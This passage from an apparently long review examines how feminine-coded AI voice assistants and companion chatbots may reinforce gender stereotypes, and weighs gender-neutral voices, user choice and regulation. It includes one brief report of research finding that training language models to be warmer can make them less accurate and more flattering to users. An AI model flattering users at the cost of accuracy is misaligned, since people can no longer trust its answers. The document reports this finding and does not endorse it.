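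Research on adults has tested situations closer to the use of real assistants but found less evidence of an effect. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) reports two online experiments, with 140 and 397 participants, on whether a male, female or gender-ambiguous voice activates gender stereotypes, meaning that it brings them to mind. The results were mixed, with signs that the voice had small effects but no sign that the conversation topic had any. If the larger experiment divided people equally among the voices, two groups had to differ by about 0.24 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. Activating a stereotype also doesn't necessarily reinforce it, because a person can think of it for a few minutes without believing it more firmly.

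A poster at a 2023 conference in Poland, *Alexa, how do we break the glass ceiling?*, addressed how voice assistants affect stereotypes about career and family, but its public listing gives no results. No study found so far has followed users for months and measured how they think of or treat women. The direct evidence is limited to one small experiment with children and two online experiments with adults.

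A long-term study would have to be large. The two groups of children differed by about 0.4 standard deviations after the videos. If the lasting effect of an ordinary assistant's voice were a tenth of that, an experiment would need about 9,800 people per voice to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Also measuring people's attitudes at the start would reduce the number needed to about 3,500 per voice, if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

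Google's random assignment of voices may already have created the groups such a study needs. Where the choice is between one female and one male voice, researchers could survey users years later and compare them by the voice Google first gave them, whether or not they had switched. Google would have to supply the records of who was given which voice.

### Flirtatious voices for sale

The portrayal of women is easier to study than its consequences. The most detailed recent example is an experiment by Ross and colleagues on sexualised synthetic voices from ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech to customers such as film and video game makers. In 2025 the company's website grouped voices by emotion, and "seductive" and "sultry" were among the top three categories. Almost all the voices listed were female-coded. Later, categories such as "flirty", "attractive" and "submissive" each offered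 two female and two male voices.

The female and male voices were equal in number but were portrayed differently. Ross and colleagues took the most popular female and male voice from each of three flirtatious categories. The female personas included "The Parisian temptress" and "The midnight enchantress", and the male ones "The velvet rogue" and "The Southern gentleman". The company had generated each voice from a written description. All three female voices were described as "breathy" and two as "honeyed", while the male voices were described as "smooth" and "like aged whiskey".

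The 120 listeners, all in the United States or Canada, heard these six voices read the company's flirtatious scripts and a neutral passage. They also heard four ordinary voices, including those of a news anchor and a documentary narrator, read the neutral passage. For each of 30 clips, they chose three adjectives from a list of 36. They described the female voices as more sexual and submissive and the male voices as more dominant. They also chose positive words more often for the male voices, while negative words were about equally common for both.

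Comparing the scripts helps separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. The table shows the share of sexual adjectives among those chosen for the flirtatious voices.

| | Flirtatious script | Neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Female voices | 57% | 36% |
| Male voices | 46% | 18% |

With a neutral text, listeners described the female voices in sexual terms twice as often as the male ones. When the script changed, most of the male voices went from "seductive" to "confident" or "serious", but most of the female voices stayed "seductive" and "sensual". Pitch doesn't explain why, since the flirtatious male voices were far deeper than the ordinary male ones (70 hertz against 111), while the female voices hardly differed (205 against 211). Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs kept the female voices sounding sexual, but they measured neither.

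Listeners also differed in how they described the flirtatious female voices. Men attracted only to women were the most likely to choose sexual words and the least likely to choose negative ones, but there were only 25 of these men, so the finding needs to be replicated. Other listeners found the same voices ridiculous. One wrote that a voice sounded "more like a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy" than like a sensual person.

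The study compared only three flirtatious voices per gender, so other voices from the same platform might compare differently. It is good evidence that a company can offer women's and men's voices in equal numbers and still portray women as more sexual and submissive. Ross and colleagues did not measure what listeners thought of women before or after listening, so the study is not evidence of spillover. The mocking comments also show that some people notice a caricature and reject it.

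### Companion characters

Companion apps, which let people chat with an invented friend or partner, raise the same problem in text and pictures. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) tested several of these apps and counted 55 instances of stereotyping and erotica, including female characters "struggling to lift heavy items while dressed in revealing clothing". The researchers had registered as male and asked for female characters, so they could not tell whether a woman would have seen the same content, though some of it appeared before they had stated any preference.

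Users write many of these characters themselves. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters, whose storylines ranged from arranged marriages and toxic relationships to experiments with gender expression. It concludes that some of this role-play can subtly reinforce gender roles. The messages show which roles people like to play, but the analysis did not test whether playing them changes anyone's beliefs.

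A female persona may also change a language model's replies, though not always in the same direction. In *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), researchers gave models gendered companion personas and tested the models for bias with an adapted word-association test. In the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, female personas showed the most bias on items about abuse and psychology but the least on items about submissiveness, where the model without a persona showed the most.

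Some users share the critics' concern. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), participants worried that the way they had seen men talk about their female companions on Replika, a companion app, could normalize objectifying women offline. The participants could not know whether these men had talked about women differently before using the app.

### Mirroring a stereotype without strengthening it

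Assistants may reflect existing stereotypes without strengthening them. *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that the men who preferred an unassertive female finance coach did so because it fitted a traditional view of women. They presumably held that view before they heard the coach, so a company that caters to them is following the stereotype.

Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that there is little evidence that people who insult assistants go on to treat other people the same way. Nobody outside the companies knows how common the insults are, because Apple, Amazon and Google don't release users' conversations. Researchers usually write the insults themselves and test the assistants' replies, as Leah Fessler did. Some real insults may also be jokes or a way to vent frustration.

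People seem to distinguish machines from humans to some extent. Lima and Morisseau cite a study by De Angeli and Brahnam in which users insulted the chatbot Jabberwacky far more often and more aggressively than people insult one another. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. But the two researchers also found that users directed more sexual abuse at female characters than at male ones. Users can therefore know that a chatbot is not a woman and still draw on their ideas about women when they abuse it.

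Lima and Morisseau also describe a finding by Strait and colleagues that people who were abusive towards robots were more abusive in their tweets generally. Strait and colleagues attributed this to antisocial tendencies that differ from person to person. So a survey that found more sexism among people who insult Alexa would not show spillover, because the sexism could have come first.

Their comparison with video games is less convincing. They point out that researchers have largely revised earlier fears that violent games make players violent, but they also cite evidence that sexist content in games affects players' attitudes. Sexist content is a closer parallel to a submissive female assistant than violence is.

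They accept that sexism towards an assistant could sometimes do harm, especially when other people hear it. Insulting Alexa in private doesn't signal to anyone else that such behavior is acceptable, but guests or children who overhear may take the insult as a comment on real women. In an experiment they cite, men with hostile attitudes to women were more likely to defend existing gender inequality after hearing sexist jokes than after neutral ones. If an audience matters this much, a smart speaker in a shared kitchen is a bigger concern than an assistant on someone's headphones, and experiments that test one person at a time would miss most of the harm.

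Feminine assistants could weaken some stereotypes. Children who saw the robot scientist and truck driver gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards. A female voice can also help women directly. In *The Sound of Support* (Hwang and Won, 2024), 178 people worked with female and male voice agents in teams made up mostly of women or mostly of men. Women in the minority performed better when an agent with a female voice was present. The experiment studied teamwork rather than beliefs about women, but it is a reason not to assume that every female-voiced machine is bad for women.

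The same assistant could also weaken one stereotype and strengthen another. A female voice that explains quantum mechanics on demand may weaken the belief that women know less about science but strengthen the belief that women should be at other people's disposal. A questionnaire that combined both beliefs into one score could show no change, so researchers would need to measure the two separately.

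## Neutral voices, user choice and regulation

Critics and designers have proposed four ways to avoid the problems of feminine-coded assistants. Companies could use voices that sound neither female nor male, drop human names and other gender cues, or make users choose a voice. Lawmakers could also regulate assistants' personas.

### Voices that sound neither female nor male

A designer who wants a gender-ambiguous voice has to adjust both its pitch and its resonance. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) reports that voices can sound ambiguous at a pitch of 145 to 165 hertz, between the averages for men and women. Women's voices have resonances about 15% to 20% higher than men's, so a voice halfway between would have resonances roughly 8% to 10% above a typical man's.

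If a voice's pitch is changed too little, listeners still hear the original gender. Mahmood and Huang used a 12% increase for their ambiguous voice. That would raise an average man's pitch from 120 to only 134 hertz, which is below the ambiguous range and may explain why participants heard the voice as fairly masculine.

The best-known ambiguous voice is Q, from a 2019 non-commercial project. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite two of its producers, who said that only half of 4,500 listeners rated it as ambiguous on a five-point scale. The other half were evenly split between hearing it as female and as male.

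Mooshammer and Etzrodt then ran their own experiment with 343 German speakers. They made many variants of one synthetic voice by altering its pitch and resonance, had listeners rate them, and picked a female, a male and an ambiguous version. Using a single source voice avoided confounds such as different speech patterns. Each participant heard one version state a fact about airplanes, penguins or love. The voice was presented as an assistant called Kim, which in German is a name for both women and men.

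About 90% of listeners placed the female and male versions of the voice at the matching end of a five-point scale. Of the 113 people who heard the ambiguous version, 46% placed it on the male side, 34% on the female side and 20% in the middle. The middle point was labelled "neither/I cannot judge", so some of that 20% may have been unsure.

Four in five listeners heard a gender in the voice, so it did poorly if the aim is for nobody to hear one. It did much better at keeping nearly everyone from hearing a woman take orders, since only a third heard it as even slightly female.

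The evidence that context affects how people hear an ambiguous voice is mixed. Listeners who thought the topic was feminine rated the voice about two points more female than those who thought the topic was masculine. But they rated the topic after hearing the voice, so the voice may have influenced their view of the topic. Mooshammer and Etzrodt assigned the topics at random, and the assigned topic had no significant effect on the voice ratings (p = 0.36). With about 38 listeners per topic, only a difference of more than half a point between two topics would have been significant, so a modest effect remains possible.

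Ambiguous voices may also make a worse impression. Mahmood and Huang's participants found theirs more robotic than either the feminine or the masculine voice, though this may be due to the processing rather than the ambiguity. In the German experiment, the ambiguous voice scored 2.97 out of 5 on traits related to getting things done, against 3.25 for the female voice and 3.21 for the male one. Only the difference from the female voice was statistically significant, and a second test that relied on fewer assumptions did not find it significant. Altering a voice could also make it harder to understand, especially for people with poor hearing. Designers can check this before release by asking listeners to write down what they hear.

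Users may prefer gendered voices. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) describes research by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason in which people felt more attached to voice assistants and self-driving cars that had a gender. They also said they would be less likely to buy a genderless voice assistant than a female or male one. This conflicts with the 2020 survey in which most people preferred a voice that was not recognisably female or male. Both results are based on what people said they would want.

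### Assistants without a human name

A company can also leave out the human name, the picture and, in a text chatbot, the voice. Live Science cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of users' interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one and 2% for a non-gendered robot. Removing gender cues may reduce sexual harassment of assistants. But if the robot also looked less human than the other two agents, that could explain part of the difference.

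People may assign a gender to an assistant that has no obvious gender cues. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, tested this in five studies with 1,552 people. Most participants watched a short video of someone using ChatGPT. When they had to say whether ChatGPT was male or female, 75% chose male.

The gender people gave ChatGPT depended heavily on the options. In another study, about 100 people could also choose "neutral", and 93% did, while 7% said male and nobody said female. So it is misleading to say that most people see ChatGPT as male, though they lean that way if they have to choose between male and female.

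Wong and Kim also measured this less directly, by asking 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name and then say which gender they associated with that name. About 69% of the names were male, 17% female and 15% neither. The most popular was Chad, probably because it sounds like "Chat". Among the gendered names, 81% were male, and 78% were still male after Wong and Kim removed every name beginning with "Ch". This method may reveal associations that people would not state openly, but it also forces them to imagine ChatGPT as a person.

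In the last study, 300 people saw ChatGPT either summarise a text or give a user emotional support. Those who saw the summary leaned towards seeing ChatGPT as male, and those who saw the emotional support leaned towards seeing it as female, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. The paper appears to describe the rating scale backwards, since it puts "definitely male" at 8 but treats higher scores as more female. Treating higher scores as more female is probably right, because the ratings in an earlier study then lean towards male, as the forced-choice answers do.

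ChatGPT's tasks can therefore act as a gender cue, and a company can't remove them the way it can remove a name. Fadaei and colleagues found something similar in live chats. Participants rated an AI instructed to be masculine as most masculine in conversations about sport and least masculine in those about relationships. Women also rated the AI as slightly more masculine than men did when it was instructed to be "neither masculine nor feminine" (p = 0.047).

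Fadaei and colleagues suggest that an apparently neutral style may seem masculine because people treat men's experience as universal. If they are right, removing feminine cues would lead fewer users to associate women with taking orders, but it might lead more users to imagine an expert as a man.

In some languages, the word for "I" is a gender cue. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) tested how Japanese pronouns affect the way people perceive ChatGPT. It seemed masculine when it used *boku* or *ore* and feminine when it used *atashi*. When it wrote *watashi* in Chinese characters, most people found its gender hard to identify, but it seemed more feminine when it wrote the same word in phonetic script. A company can therefore make a Japanese text chatbot seem fairly neutral by having it write *watashi* in Chinese characters. This wouldn't work for a voice assistant, because both spellings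 sound the same.

Nonhuman names carry connotations too. Martin and Mason named their products "Miuu" because it sounded neutral, but participants still assumed that Miuu was a "he" or a "she". Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite evidence that people associate gender with the sound of a name, with colours, and with round or angular shapes, so even Google's colour labels for its voices may not be entirely neutral.

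The same objection applies to the suggestion that forecasters stop giving storms human names. If they used animals instead, people might flee from Hurricane Wolf but stay home for Hurricane Lamb. Numbers would avoid this, but they are easier to confuse when two storms approach at once. Forecasters could instead test words and keep only those that sound equally threatening. A storm's name is used for only a few days, whereas an assistant keeps its name for years, so any connotation affects every user for as long as the product lasts.

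### The problem with a voice switch

Making users choose a voice, as Apple has done with Siri since 2021, lets people have a gendered voice if they like one, and means the company no longer decides that most users will hear a woman. But *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* argues that offering a choice creates a dilemma.

The team that built the event assistant worried that adding a female voice with the same personality would turn the choice into "a referendum on gender", because the two voices would differ only in gender. Users would also judge the same words differently in each voice, so they might think they were choosing between two personalities.

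The team therefore proposed making any second agent a separate character, so that organisers could choose between agents by how they behave. But if the designers make the female character warmer and more deferential, they build the stereotype into the product. They could also make the female version less reliable, because training a language model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more inclined to flatter users, according to research cited in the paper.

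A company can check for such differences before release. The paper proposes giving an agent 15 standard prompts, changing only a gender cue in its instructions, and scoring whether its behavior changes, for example by becoming less authoritative. The team has used the prompts to compare 17 characters that ran on the same software. All answered factual questions correctly and differed mainly in tone and in how much they added, so separate personalities need not differ in accuracy, at least on simple facts. But these are case studies of the team's own designs, and they did not measure how users chose.

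The dilemma is less severe if a company offers several voices of each gender and makes personality a separate setting. Users could then choose between female voices by accent or pace, and combine any voice with a brisk or chatty manner. Some would still pair a female voice with a deferential manner, but the company would not have chosen that pairing for them.

The effect of making users choose a voice depends on which one they pick. Suppose every user of an assistant now hears a female voice, and 70% pick one when the company makes them choose. That 70% would still be giving orders to a female voice. Google's method of assigning the first voice at random would bring the share closer to 50%, since few people switch, but more users would start with a voice they didn't want. On a speaker shared by a family, one adult chooses the voice everyone hears, including the children critics worry about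 most.

Martin suggests using gender to challenge stereotypes instead of hiding it, for example with a male robot that helps with nursing or a female one that does calculations. The experiment in which children watched cartoons of female robot scientists and truck drivers supports the idea. However, if a company followed Martin's advice, some customers might trust its product less at first, since people in Videira and DeAndrea's study gave very feminine assistants their lowest credibility ratings on masculine tasks.

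### What current law covers

In *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa argues that existing law largely misses the harm done by feminine-coded assistants. Vijeyarasa wants legislation to treat gendered harm as high-risk and to require gender-based impact assessments. Companies would have to show that they had minimised such harm or face penalties.

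The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes extra duties on others that it classes as high-risk. In the Live Science version of the article, Vijeyarasa writes that most assistants will not count as high-risk, and that stereotyping or normalizing harassment is not serious enough to be banned. An assistant that distorted people's behavior and promoted dangerous conduct would be illegal, but that is an extreme case.

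This reading fits the structure of the Act, which classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. An assistant that screens job applicants is high-risk and one that sets kitchen timers is not, whether it is called Emma or James. The Act also requires companies to let people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure is unlikely to prevent gender stereotyping, because participants in many of the experiments knew they were dealing with a machine and still stereotyped it.

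Other countries do little more. According to Vijeyarasa, Canada requires gender-based impact assessments only for government systems, and Australia plans to rely on its existing laws.

Anti-discrimination law usually protects people whom an employer, landlord or seller treats worse because of their sex. It does not protect Alexa, and a woman who objects to Alexa's voice would struggle to show that Amazon had treated her worse than a man. *Gendered AI and the role of data protection law* (Ní Loideáin and Adams, 2018) looks to data protection rules instead. These offer an existing procedure, because they can require companies to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. But choosing a default voice does not in itself use anyone's personal data.

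International law on women's rights comes closest to addressing the problem. The UN convention on discrimination against women commits governments to work towards eliminating practices based on "stereotyped roles for men and women". In 2026 the committee that monitors the convention adopted new guidance on stereotypes (Ortego, *CEDAW at 45*, 2026). The March draft of that guidance, *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (CEDAW Committee, 2026), covers speech AI and asks governments to regulate companies that promote stereotypes. It also calls for AI rules that require companies to prevent, identify and remedy gender bias.

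The draft also treats "positive" stereotypes as harmful, so by its reasoning a company could not defend a feminine persona by saying that it portrays women as warm and helpful. But the draft does not mention assistants' names, voices or personas. Such guidance tells governments how to interpret the convention and does not bind companies directly. The United States, home to Apple, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, has never ratified the convention. Searches so far have found no law or technical standard from 2025 or 2026 that deals specifically with gendered personas.

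Vijeyarasa argues that voluntary codes cannot change entrenched norms, but some companies have changed their assistants without a law. Vijeyarasa reports in an academic article that the Brazilian bank Bradesco recorded 95,000 offensive messages to its feminine-coded chatbot, BIA, in 2020. The next year, the bank joined UNESCO in a campaign that made BIA's replies firmer, so that BIA asked offensive users to change how they talked. Without the total number of messages, the figure doesn't show how common abuse was, but it was enough to persuade the bank to act. The best argument for a legal rule is that a company can reverse a voluntary change at any time.

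A law that penalised companies for reinforcing stereotypes would be hard to enforce while there is so little evidence of spillover, because a regulator could not say how much harm a particular voice had done or how much a company had to reduce it. A broad rule might also discourage useful products. Vijeyarasa acknowledges that assistants with a female persona can advance women's rights, and cites chatbots in Kenya that have improved young people's access to information about sexual and reproductive health.

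Narrower rules would be easier to check. A regulator could require companies to let users choose a voice during set-up and to make the assistant's replies to harassment equally firm whichever voice is used. An inspector could test both in an afternoon by setting up a new device and repeating the same insults to each voice.
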